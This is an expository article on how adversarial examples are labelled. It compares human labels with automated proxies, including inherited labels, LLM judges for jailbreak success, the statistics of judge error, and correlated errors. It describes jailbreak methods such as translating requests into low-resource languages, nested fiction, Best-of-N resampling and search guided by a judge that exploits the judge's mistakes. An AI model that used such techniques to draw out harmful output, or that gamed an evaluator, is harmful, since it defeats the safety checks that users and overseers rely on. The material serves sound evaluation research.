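# Human and Machine Labels for Adversarial Examples: Cost, Reliability and What Each Can Establish

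## Why a counterexample needs a label

An adversarial example is an input built, usually by deliberate search, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes to a picture too small for the eye to notice could change such a classifier's answer. Researchers have since built adversarial examples for many other kinds of model, including chatbots. They use these examples to probe security, compare defences and support claims that one model is more robust than another.

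A search program can detect on its own that a model's output has changed, but it needs the right answer to show that the new output is wrong. People can supply that answer by looking at the input, but they are slow, cost money and make mistakes, so most studies use an automated substitute. A real counterexample is an input on which the model is wrong by the standard of its own task, and a reported failure may not be one if the substitute is poor.

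### The definition

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, put the idea formally. A classifier f assigns one of K labels to every possible digital image, static and noise included. An oracle o, which stands for human judgement, also assigns one of the K labels, but only to images in a smaller set O, its domain. A counterexample is any image x such that

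x ∈ O and f(x) ≠ o(x).

The domain O matters because a classifier can only mislabel an input that has a correct label. A digit classifier has to return some digit even for a photograph of a car, but no digit would be correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, handle such cases by giving the oracle one extra output, a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. Definitions of O also differ. Song and colleagues meant it to contain images that look realistic to people, while Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, include any input with a recognisable class, however odd it looks.

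In an experiment the oracle is a labelling procedure, and these procedures also differ. Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose a label or "N/A", and the majority vote decided. Tramèr and colleagues required more than 70% of their labellers to agree. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to fool classifiers that tell birds from bicycles, in which every judge had to call an image unambiguous for it to count. If a model labels a picture "bicycle" and four out of five judges see a bird, the picture is a counterexample under the majority rule and the 70% rule, but it does not count in the contest.

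### Inheriting the label

Most work on adversarial images has avoided asking people anything. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that a classifier labelled correctly, worked out for each pixel value which direction of change would raise the classifier's error, and moved every value by the same small amount in that direction:

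η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its label in the dataset, θ the classifier's parameters, J the error measure used in training, and η the change added to the image. The value of ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the original shows a panda, and the classifier labels the altered copy a gibbon.

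The demonstration needed no new human label. The original image was already labeled "panda" in the dataset, and the change was small enough that the altered copy could keep that label. In the notation above, the experimenter assumes that o(x + η) = o(x) = y, so the test for a counterexample reduces to f(x + η) ≠ y, which a computer can check millions of times. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this substitution when describing how a model can train on such images, writing that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human one.

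The assumption that the original label still applies is hard to dispute for changes of 0.007, since a camera or a file format discards differences of about that size. For handwritten digits, though, the same paper used changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, on the grounds that people can still read the images. That is a claim about human judgement, and it may be false for particular images. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels, within a limit that studies of pixel-count attacks commonly allow. The inherited label is still "3", which hides the error of a classifier that keeps answering "3" and records a false error for one that correctly switches to "5".

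Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance is out of reach in general, because building one is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly. A perfect measure would be aligned with the oracle, meaning that for every input, all inputs with the same label are nearer than any input with a different label. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new image without error by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. The proof covers only perfect alignment, so a rough metric could still work well enough for small changes of a familiar kind.

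An adversarial example made from scratch has no original image from which to inherit a label. Song and colleagues pointed out that, instead of putting stickers on an existing stop sign, an attacker could manufacture a new one, with a different font and size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not. To simulate such attacks, they trained a generative model, a network that draws an image from a string of random numbers and a requested class, and searched over the random numbers for images that a classifier got wrong. The requested class then serves as the label. Dunn and colleagues, who trained a generator directly to fool a given classifier, saw that this label could be wrong. The generator might draw the "7" that the attacker wants the classifier to report instead of the requested "3", and the classifier would then be right. Both groups paid people to check that the images showed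 the requested class.

### Validity, label preservation and imperceptibility

The phrase "the change does not matter" can refer to three different properties of an altered input. The input is valid if people can confidently give it some label from the task. It preserves its label if they give it the same label as the original. It is imperceptible if they do not notice that it was altered.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, report a generated image that was valid but did not preserve its label. Sinvad, one of the programs they studied, encodes an image as a short list of numbers, changes one of them at random and decodes the result. Starting from a house number "5", it produced an image that the classifier no longer read as a 5, which Sinvad counts as a classifier failure. The image was valid because human assessors could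 recognise a digit in it, but they read that digit as a "1". If the classifier also answered "1", it made no mistake. If it answered "7", it misread a 1, but the failure was recorded as a misread 5.

Such an image could well pass for unaltered, because Riccio and Tonella found that Sinvad's output looked like real house numbers. DeepXplore, another program in their study, can just as easily produce the opposite combination. It brightens a whole handwritten digit or covers part of it with random pixels. People still read most of the results as the original digit, even though the black background has often turned grey and the alteration is obvious.

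Which of these properties a study has to check depends on its claim. To show that a classifier erred, it is enough that the input is valid and that the label is right for the input in its current form. Imperceptibility matters when the attack also has to get past a person. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes it in the definition of an "unrestricted adversarial example". The label people most often choose must stay the same, the model's answer must differ from that label, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks must be within a tolerance Δ of the average for untouched images (0.2 in the paper's own analysis). The comparison with untouched images is sensible because old, low-resolution photographs can look odd to a modern viewer without any tampering. But the definition requires an original image, so it excludes the images that Song and colleagues generated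 from scratch and called by the same name.

### When the output is text

For a chatbot, the input is a prompt and the output is free text. In the most studied case, the jailbreak, an attacker words a prompt so that the model complies with a request it should refuse. Researchers start from a list of harmful requests, so they know in advance that the model should refuse every one. They don't know whether it complied until someone judges its response, which may run to several paragraphs.

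Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this verdict as a judge J(q, y), which takes the original request q and the model's response y and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is commonly the share of requests for which at least one of the permitted attempts receives a 1. Because the judge uses the original request, the label remains valid even if the attacker rewrites the prompt beyond recognition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers had to limit the change, whereas a harmful response is a failure whatever the prompt was. The distance between prompts therefore cannot determine the label. A few prompts still have to be ruled out by hand, such as one that supplies harmful text and asks the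 model to repeat it.

The difficulty now lies in the word "harmful", which, as Rando and colleagues stress, has no formal definition. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found that earlier studies variously judged success by whether the response opened with a set phrase, by a trained classifier, or by the researchers' own reading. Nguyen and colleagues show how much this choice can change the measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. A keyword rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A trained classifier counted 94, and a language model with written scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The team read the 50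 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

On an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, the language model found 56 successes and the trained classifier found none, so the language model was not simply the strictest of the three judges. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, and that finding out takes independent reference labels for individual responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue more broadly that many published conclusions about safer systems or stronger attacks rest on success rates that are not comparable or do not validly measure what they are meant to.

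Human labels are less reliable for harmful instructions than for digits. Almost anyone can read a "5", but Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

### The oracle problem and its substitutes

Software engineers met this difficulty much earlier. They call a procedure that tells correct program behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden in 1978. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), defines a test oracle as a partial function, which means it may have no answer for some tests. The survey compares it with a "ground truth" that always has the right answer but that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts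 everything correct. Where no specification or other artefact can serve as an oracle, a person has to judge each result, and the effort this takes is called the "human oracle cost".

Machine learning researchers use automated proxies to try to avoid that cost. Apart from simple rules such as keyword matching, these proxies are listed below in rough order of how much each requires us to assume.

1. An inherited label copies the answer from the original input. It assumes only that the alteration was too small to change that answer.
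2. The intended class of a generator serves as the label of whatever the generator draws. This assumes that the picture matches the request.
3. A distance metric puts a number on the difference between original and altered input, and a threshold on that number decides whether the label still holds. The assumption is that the number tracks what people see, for every kind of change an attacker might make.
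4. An anomaly detector learns what the training data look like and rejects inputs that do not fit. SelfOracle, one of two detectors that Riccio and Tonella tested, compresses and rebuilds each image and rejects those it rebuilds badly. It bears on validity alone and supplies no label, and it assumes that what is unfamiliar to a network is unrecognisable to people.
5. Agreement among models replaces the label with a vote or a comparison. DeepXplore in its original form looked for inputs on which several models gave different answers. Errors that the models share go unseen, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that one adversarial example often fools models of different designs.
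6. A trained classifier learns verdicts from human judgements. The one in the jailbreak study learned from pairs of responses in which annotators had preferred one for being more helpful and harmless. Using it assumes that such preferences carry over to the question of whether an attack succeeded, and to responses unlike those in its training data.
7. A prompted language model receives written instructions in place of training examples. In the same study it noted whether the response was a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), rated its specificity s and its convincingness c from 1 to 5, and the published formula combines these as (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8. Scores above 0.5 counted as success, so a compliant answer rated 3 on both scales just missed. This assumes that the model applies the instructions as their author meant them.

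A proxy built from a model can also give misleading results if the system under test contains a similar model. Rando and colleagues give the example of a defence that filters a chatbot's responses with a model much like the judge. The defence can score almost perfectly and still let through the responses that the judge fails to recognise.

### Scoring a proxy against people

To find out how good a proxy is, researchers have people label the same items and count the four combinations of proxy and human labels. In this invented example, a judge and a human panel both assessed 200 responses.

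| | People: failure | People: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: failure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Proxy: no failure | 5 | 165 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the proxy's reported failures that people confirm, here 15 of 30, or 50%. Recall is the share of human-confirmed failures that the proxy reports, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-failures that the proxy reports as failures, 15 of 180, or about 8%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because false reports worsen both. Harmless responses far outnumber failures here, so the judge's 15 false reports are half of its 30 reports but only a twelfth of the 180 harmless responses. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a sound oracle that gives a verdict on every item has 100% recall for failures, and a complete one has 100% precision.

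Raw agreement is the share of items on which proxy and people give the same verdict, (15 + 165)/200, or 90%. It flatters. A judge that never reported any failure would also agree with the panel on 90% of these responses. Chance-corrected agreement removes this effect, most often in the form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if proxy and people gave their verdicts independently, each at their own overall rate. In the table pₑ is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78, so κ is 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55. For the judge that never reports a failure, pₑ equals pₒ and κ is 0.

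All of these figures treat the human labels as correct, so they depend on how each study collected those labels. Riccio and Tonella had two people assess each image and discarded any on which the two disagreed, so their comparison of detectors with people covers only images that were easy enough for both to agree on.

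## What a labeller that makes mistakes can establish

Recall and the false-positive rate also determine what failure rate a researcher will report when nobody checks the machine's labels. Among the real failures, a judge flags a share equal to its recall, and among all other responses a share equal to its false-positive rate. Adding the two groups gives

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate),

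which is the same as

reported rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues derive this equation for attack success rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and credits Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who in 1978 used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

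Suppose a model fails on 2% of its responses, and a judge has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 1,000 responses, 20 are real failures, and the judge flags 19 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. A researcher who counts all 68 flags as failures reports a failure rate of 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Only 19 of the 68 flags are correct, so the judge's precision is 28%.

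Precision is so low because real failures are rare, even though a flag is strong evidence of one. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on verification, gives a quick way to calculate this. A flag multiplies the odds that a response is a real failure by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 95/5, or 19. The odds were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, before the flag, and are 19 to 49 after it.

Precision therefore gets worse as models get safer. If developers cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the reported rate falls only from 6.8% to 5.2%, and precision drops to about 4%. *NOVA* (2026) derives the same effect for AI systems that propose discoveries and keep whatever a verifier accepts. If the verifier's false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid candidates can enter the collection faster than new genuine ones once genuine ones become scarce.

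Judge errors can also lower a measured rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. By the equation, the two kinds of error cancel for a model that is right 75% of the time. The judge overstates the accuracy of any model below that level and understates the accuracy of any model above it.

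How much labelling errors matter depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Robustness studies mostly claim that a failure exists, that failures occur at a certain rate, that one model is more robust than another, or that a search found no failures.

### Claiming that a failure exists

A researcher needs only one real failure to show that a model can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of adversarial testing an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism of success rates. The judge only has to supply candidates for a person to read. In the example above, someone who read the 68 flagged responses in random order would reach the first real failure after three or four on average, and would find at least one among the first ten 97% of the time. The judge's low precision adds some reading time, but the one real failure it missed doesn't affect the claim.

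*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes the same division of labour in economic theory. It used a second AI system to look for errors in AI-assisted proofs and treated each reported error as a lead to check, because some of the system's objections came from mismatched conventions or demands for unnecessary generality.

Without the human check, a single flag establishes little. In the example it is wrong 72% of the time.

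### Claiming a rate

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

With the figures above, this is (6.8 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 2%. When failures are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. For the same 68 flags, it is 3.1% if the researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 4%, 0.9% at 6%, and negative at 7%. So a researcher can claim a 2% failure rate only if someone has measured the labeller's error rates against human labels, with some precision, on responses like the ones under test. Statisticians have built estimators that make this correction using a small human-labelled sample.

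A rate can also be nearly right when many of the individual labels are wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on whether recommended titles appeared in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. That judge would be acceptable for estimating how often the recommender invents titles, but a poor source of individual examples.

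### Claiming that one model is more robust than another

Comparisons look safer, since one might expect the judge's errors to affect both models equally. If both models really do face the same recall and false-positive rate, then subtracting one reported rate from the other removes the stand-alone false-positive term and leaves

reported difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference.

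*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) bases its analysis of comparisons on this factor, which statisticians call Youden's J. As long as recall exceeds the false-positive rate, the more robust model still scores higher for robustness on average, but the measured gap is smaller than the true one. A judge with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reduces a true gap of 10 points to 9, while a judge with 70% and 30% reduces it to 4. Sampling noise hides a smaller gap more easily, so a researcher using the second judge needs at least five times as many responses to detect the difference.

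The ranking can reverse if the error rates differ between the models:

| | True failure rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Model B | 6% | 90% | 10% | 14.8% |

Model B is more robust, but anyone who relies on the judge will choose A. Such errors can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems that both actually fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's labels give a failure rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because its mistakes are mostly false positives on the first and mostly misses on the second.

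Such differences are likely in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook one safe behaviour of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models. The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Attacks that append nonsense strings to a prompt may produce more rambling, invented answers, and common judges tend to count some of these as successes.

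More capable models can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used a well-known set of programming exercises whose original tests are thin, and treated the results of a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Their recall for failures was therefore 98.5% for the weaker model and 69% for the stronger one, which favours the stronger model. Iyengar found a similar effect with reward models, which give each answer a score. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the smaller one. The effect disappeared when he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but a pass-or-fail test has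 no threshold to adjust.

Fiedler found a full reversal on real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other), but did considerably better on Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). When two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in error rates is enough to produce a false winner. On mathematics questions, the judges treated the two models more evenly and the true gap was only 0.3 points, yet the raw verdicts still put Gemma behind by about 4 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

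### Claiming that no failures were found

Suppose a researcher draws n responses independently and the judge flags none of them. The chance that any one response is a real failure and that the judge flags it is recall × true rate. The chance of seeing no flags at all is therefore at most

(1 − recall × true rate)ⁿ.

If the true rate were 3/(n × recall), the chance of the labeller finding no true positives in n responses would be about e⁻³, or 5%. A researcher whose labeller finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/(n × recall). For 1,000 responses, this limit is about 0.3% if recall is 95% and 1% if recall is 30%. If the recall is unknown, the researcher can't report a limit.

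Learning theorists use the same argument. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies it to a program that learns to check proofs and has made no mistakes on m examples. Its bound has an extra term that grows with the number of candidate checkers, because a bad checker is more likely to pass by luck when there are more candidates. A similar problem arises when a robustness study tries twenty defences and reports the one with no flags. For the 95% to cover all twenty, the 3 in the formula has to become about 6.

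The bound applies only to the kind of input that the researcher sampled. A thousand clean responses to plainly worded requests do not show how the model would respond to the same requests in Zulu, which an attacker is free to use. The draws also have to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of ten requests do not count as a thousand trials. The recall used in the bound has to be the judge's recall for the failures that might occur, because a judge that caught 95% of blatant failures in an earlier test may still miss most of the subtle ones. *Theorist Toolbox* draws the same conclusion about proofs, where a checker's failure to break a claim shows only that the attempts it made did not work.

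A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 50 of 1,000 harmless responses, so a judge that flags none must have a far lower rate. Setting a strict threshold is one way to get that lower rate, but it also reduces recall.

### How search accumulates false positives

The calculations so far assume one response per prompt. Attackers try many times, and one flagged attempt is usually enough for a prompt to count as broken. If the judge flags a single attempt with probability q, the chance of at least one flag in K independent attempts is

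1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

If a judge with a 1% false-positive rate scores a model that never fails, the model will appear broken on 1% of prompts after one try per prompt, 63% after 100 tries, and practically all of them after 1,000. A model that does fail on 1% of attempts, scored by a perfect judge, produces the same figures, so we can't distinguish the two models by success rate alone.

To keep the spurious share below 5% over 100 tries, the judge's false-positive rate must be at most about 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 6,000 human-labelled harmless responses with no false flags, by the "three over n" rule above. Some attacks make 10,000 tries per prompt, which requires a rate a hundred times lower.

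Nguyen and colleagues ran such a search without a jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model, and collected 100 responses to each. In their main benchmark, neither the keyword rule nor the language-model judge had counted any success for these unaltered requests. With 100 responses per request, the keyword rule counted success on every request and the language model on half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which explains part of the keyword figure. Nguyen and colleagues take the result as a sign that a model that refuses a request may still respond unsafely when the request is repeated. They may well be right, but without human labels, the language model's 50% could include many false positives.

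The number of tries can also change a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that on another model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt beat DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses, while DeepInception had one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

The best evidence on false positives under repeated sampling comes from a different use of the same procedure. Developers often have a model write many solutions to a programming task and keep the first one that passes some tests. A false positive is then a wrong program that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this method has a ceiling. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they do not make a passing program likelier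 to be correct, so accuracy can never exceed the precision of the tests. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a single task, when the developer picks at random among the accepted candidates:

chance of a correct result = precision × (1 − (1 − q)ᴷ),

where q is now the chance that the tests accept any one attempt.

The problem is worse across many tasks, where Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false positives among the programs that passed rose with the number of attempts. This surprised them at first, because the attempts are independent. It happens because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and wrong programs make up more of what passes on the hard tasks that remain. When the researchers assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted.

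An attack on a chatbot has the same structure, with prompts in place of tasks. Suppose a model fails 20% of the time on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the other 90, and the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. One try per prompt yields about three flags, of which roughly two are correct. After 100 tries per prompt, the judge has flagged all 10 prompts on which the model can fail, but also about 57 of the 90 on which it never does, so most of the prompts added by the extra tries are false positives.

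False counterexamples do further damage if developers train on them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls a large sampling budget for building mathematical reasoning training data a "probability amplifier", because it gives wrong solutions that would rarely pass a verifier enough chances to do so. According to *NOVA*, a system trained on such errors may generate more of them in the next round.

### Optimising against the judge

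An attack that uses the judge's score to decide what to try next can raise the false-positive rate, whereas random sampling leaves it unchanged. A rate of 1% is an average over some collection of harmless responses, and the errors usually have a pattern. For example, the judge might wrongly flag any response with confident numbered steps, whatever they describe. A random search would produce such responses 1% of the time, but an optimiser could find a prompt that always produces them. The judge could then be wrong on every attempt while the attack's score keeps rising. This is most likely with a robust model, because the search can find few real failures and exploiting the judge's mistakes is the easiest way to raise the score. An error rate measured on ordinary responses is then of no use for interpreting the attack's results.

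Even choosing the highest-scoring response from a random batch changes the relevant error rate. Iyengar proves that, as the batch grows, the chance that the chosen response is correct approaches the precision at the top of the score range, which may be better or worse than the precision over all accepted responses. Iyengar found both cases. On a set of mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose the answer. On difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

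*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this problem in jailbreak attacks, using human labels for several thousand responses that a judge had flagged. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks shown, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search. The researchers found no consistent rise in human-rated harmfulness as the attacks progressed, and suggest that the attacks may be exploiting noise in the judge. The evidence for that is weaker, because the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. People also labelled only responses that one judge had flagged, so their labels would not have shown an increase in the overall number of harmful responses.

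*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to repeated sampling. After a correction for false positives, success rates fell markedly in some settings, but sampling still found far more failures than a single try and was often less affected by false positives. Part of the disagreement comes from how the correction is calculated. If precision is 50% and a prompt has five flagged responses, multiplying by precision gives a 50% chance that the prompt is broken. The 2025 paper instead estimates the chance that at least one flag is real, which is 97% if the five are independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that mislabels one response to a prompt is likely to mislabel similar ones. The first method underestimates the chance for prompts with many flags, and the second overestimates it if the judge repeats the same mistake. Reading a few of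 the flagged responses for each prompt would show which estimate is closer.

### When the proxy and the model share mistakes

A different problem arises when the judge has to work out the right answer itself. If the tested model gives a wrong answer and the judge would give the same one, the judge marks it correct and the failure is not counted. Suppose a model fails on 10% of questions, and the judge shares half of those mistakes and makes no other errors. Its recall is then 50%, and the reported failure rate is 5%. If the judge were an identical copy of the model and always gave the same answers, the reported rate would be zero. A larger test set would not help, because the judge would still share the same proportion of the model's mistakes.

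*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on a standard collection of benchmarks by using each model in turn as the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. Comparing a model from the judge's own provider with a competitor's model therefore violates the condition of equal error rates.

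Researchers often respond by having several judges vote, which works only to the extent that the judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the overlap in nine language models' errors and concluded that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than the other until they accounted for the shared errors.

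Whether a majority vote helps depends on how many judges a typical wrong answer fools, because voting amplifies whatever most judges believe. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one vote with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, a proportionally larger increase for the wrong answers. On difficult science questions, fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, and using nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

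Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with so-called decision models from two vendors and found that both tended to make the same errors. Possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters whose labels served as the truth. If a human label is wrong, every judge that labels the item correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

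### Human labels contain errors too

One objection to the whole comparison is that human labels also have a false-positive rate and a recall, and the reported-rate equation is the same whoever does the labelling. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, the judge may be a person. Annotators who wrongly call 3% of harmless responses harmful and catch 90% of the harmful ones will report a true rate of 2% as 4.7%.

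The objection is correct, and it applies even to the claim that a failure exists. In the first example, the odds that a flagged response was a real failure were 19 to 49. If a person with the same error rates as the judge, but independent errors, confirms the flag, the odds rise to 361 to 49, a probability of 88%. If a second such person also confirms it, the probability rises above 99%. One human check is therefore enough when the failure is obvious to anyone who looks, as with a misread digit, but two or three are better when it is a matter of judgement.

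Human errors still differ from machine errors, because for tasks such as reading digits, what people see defines the correct label. A panel's majority is therefore close to the right answer, and adding people brings it closer. If each of three annotators errs 3% of the time, independently, their majority errs about 0.3% of the time. Adding copies of a machine judge only gives a more exact estimate of the label that judge tends to give. People have less of an advantage when labelling harmful instructions, because a whole panel of non-experts may be wrong about whether the instructions would work.

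Search also affects automated judges and human annotators differently. An attack program can query a judge thousands of times per prompt and exploit what it learns, whereas annotators usually see only the results, so the search does not target their errors. A large search can still lead to many human errors. If it produces 1,000 false flags and a single annotator with a 3% false-positive rate checks them, the annotator will wrongly confirm about 30 as failures.

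People are also less likely than a related model to make the same mistakes as the tested model, if they label independently. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict next to each item, which *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges as a source of bias towards that verdict. Annotators who defer to the verdict will repeat some of the judge's errors, making the judge appear more accurate than it is.

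## Experiments in which people relabel adversarial images

Studies of image classifiers usually use the inherited label as the automated proxy, and most never measure how often it is wrong. A few research groups have measured this by showing people the altered images and asking what they see. Their results range from almost full agreement with the inherited label to almost none.

### Relabelling a robust classifier's failures

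Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the errors that a standard benchmark recorded for their best classifier. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, dog, ship and truck. AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, alters the 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Any answer that differs from the original label counts as an error. The classifier scored 73.71% under attack, a record in 2024, so 2,629 of its answers were counted as errors.

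Three members of the research group labelled those 2,629 altered images and the unaltered originals, working at their own pace over several days. For each image, they had to choose one of the ten classes and rate their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, labelled the altered images under similar instructions.

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images. The paper reports that this is 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions, which implies a clean accuracy of about 89% if the 25% is in percentage points, or 85% if it is a relative drop. GPT-4 gave the original label to 1,160 (44%) of the altered images. AutoAttack altered these images to fool the classifier, not GPT-4, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 is more robust than the classifier.

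Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. The inherited label's precision was therefore about 72%, and more than a quarter of the reported failures were on invalid images.

For 39% of the 727 images (about 280), most people gave the same new label as the classifier. For example, a photograph of a horse might now look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. People can label them with confidence, so they are valid in the sense used earlier, but they have not kept their original label. Under the definition f(x) ≠ o(x), the classifier made no mistake on them. The remaining images are ambiguous and show no clear object, so no label would have been correct.

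When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727 images, the classifier's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. If they had instead kept the deceptive images and counted the classifier's answers as correct, the score would have been about 80%. Either way, around a fifth of the measured error came from the labels. The estimated human score on the full test was 90.46%, assuming that people could read every image the classifier got right. The classifier was about 17 points below this estimate, a smaller gap than the 26 points between it and a perfect score.

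On a benchmark that counts every changed prediction as an error, a classifier can therefore score 100% only by reporting the old class for images in which people now see something else.

The level of the ceiling remains uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used, and they regard the human score of 90.46% as support. But people also mislabelled some of the clean originals. Between 30% and 40% of their errors on altered images would probably have occurred without any attack, so the attack accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 points they lost. The images were also a difficult selection. The classifier got 6.32% of the test images wrong before any attack, and the benchmark normally counts such images as failures. They would make up about 630 of the 2,629 images.

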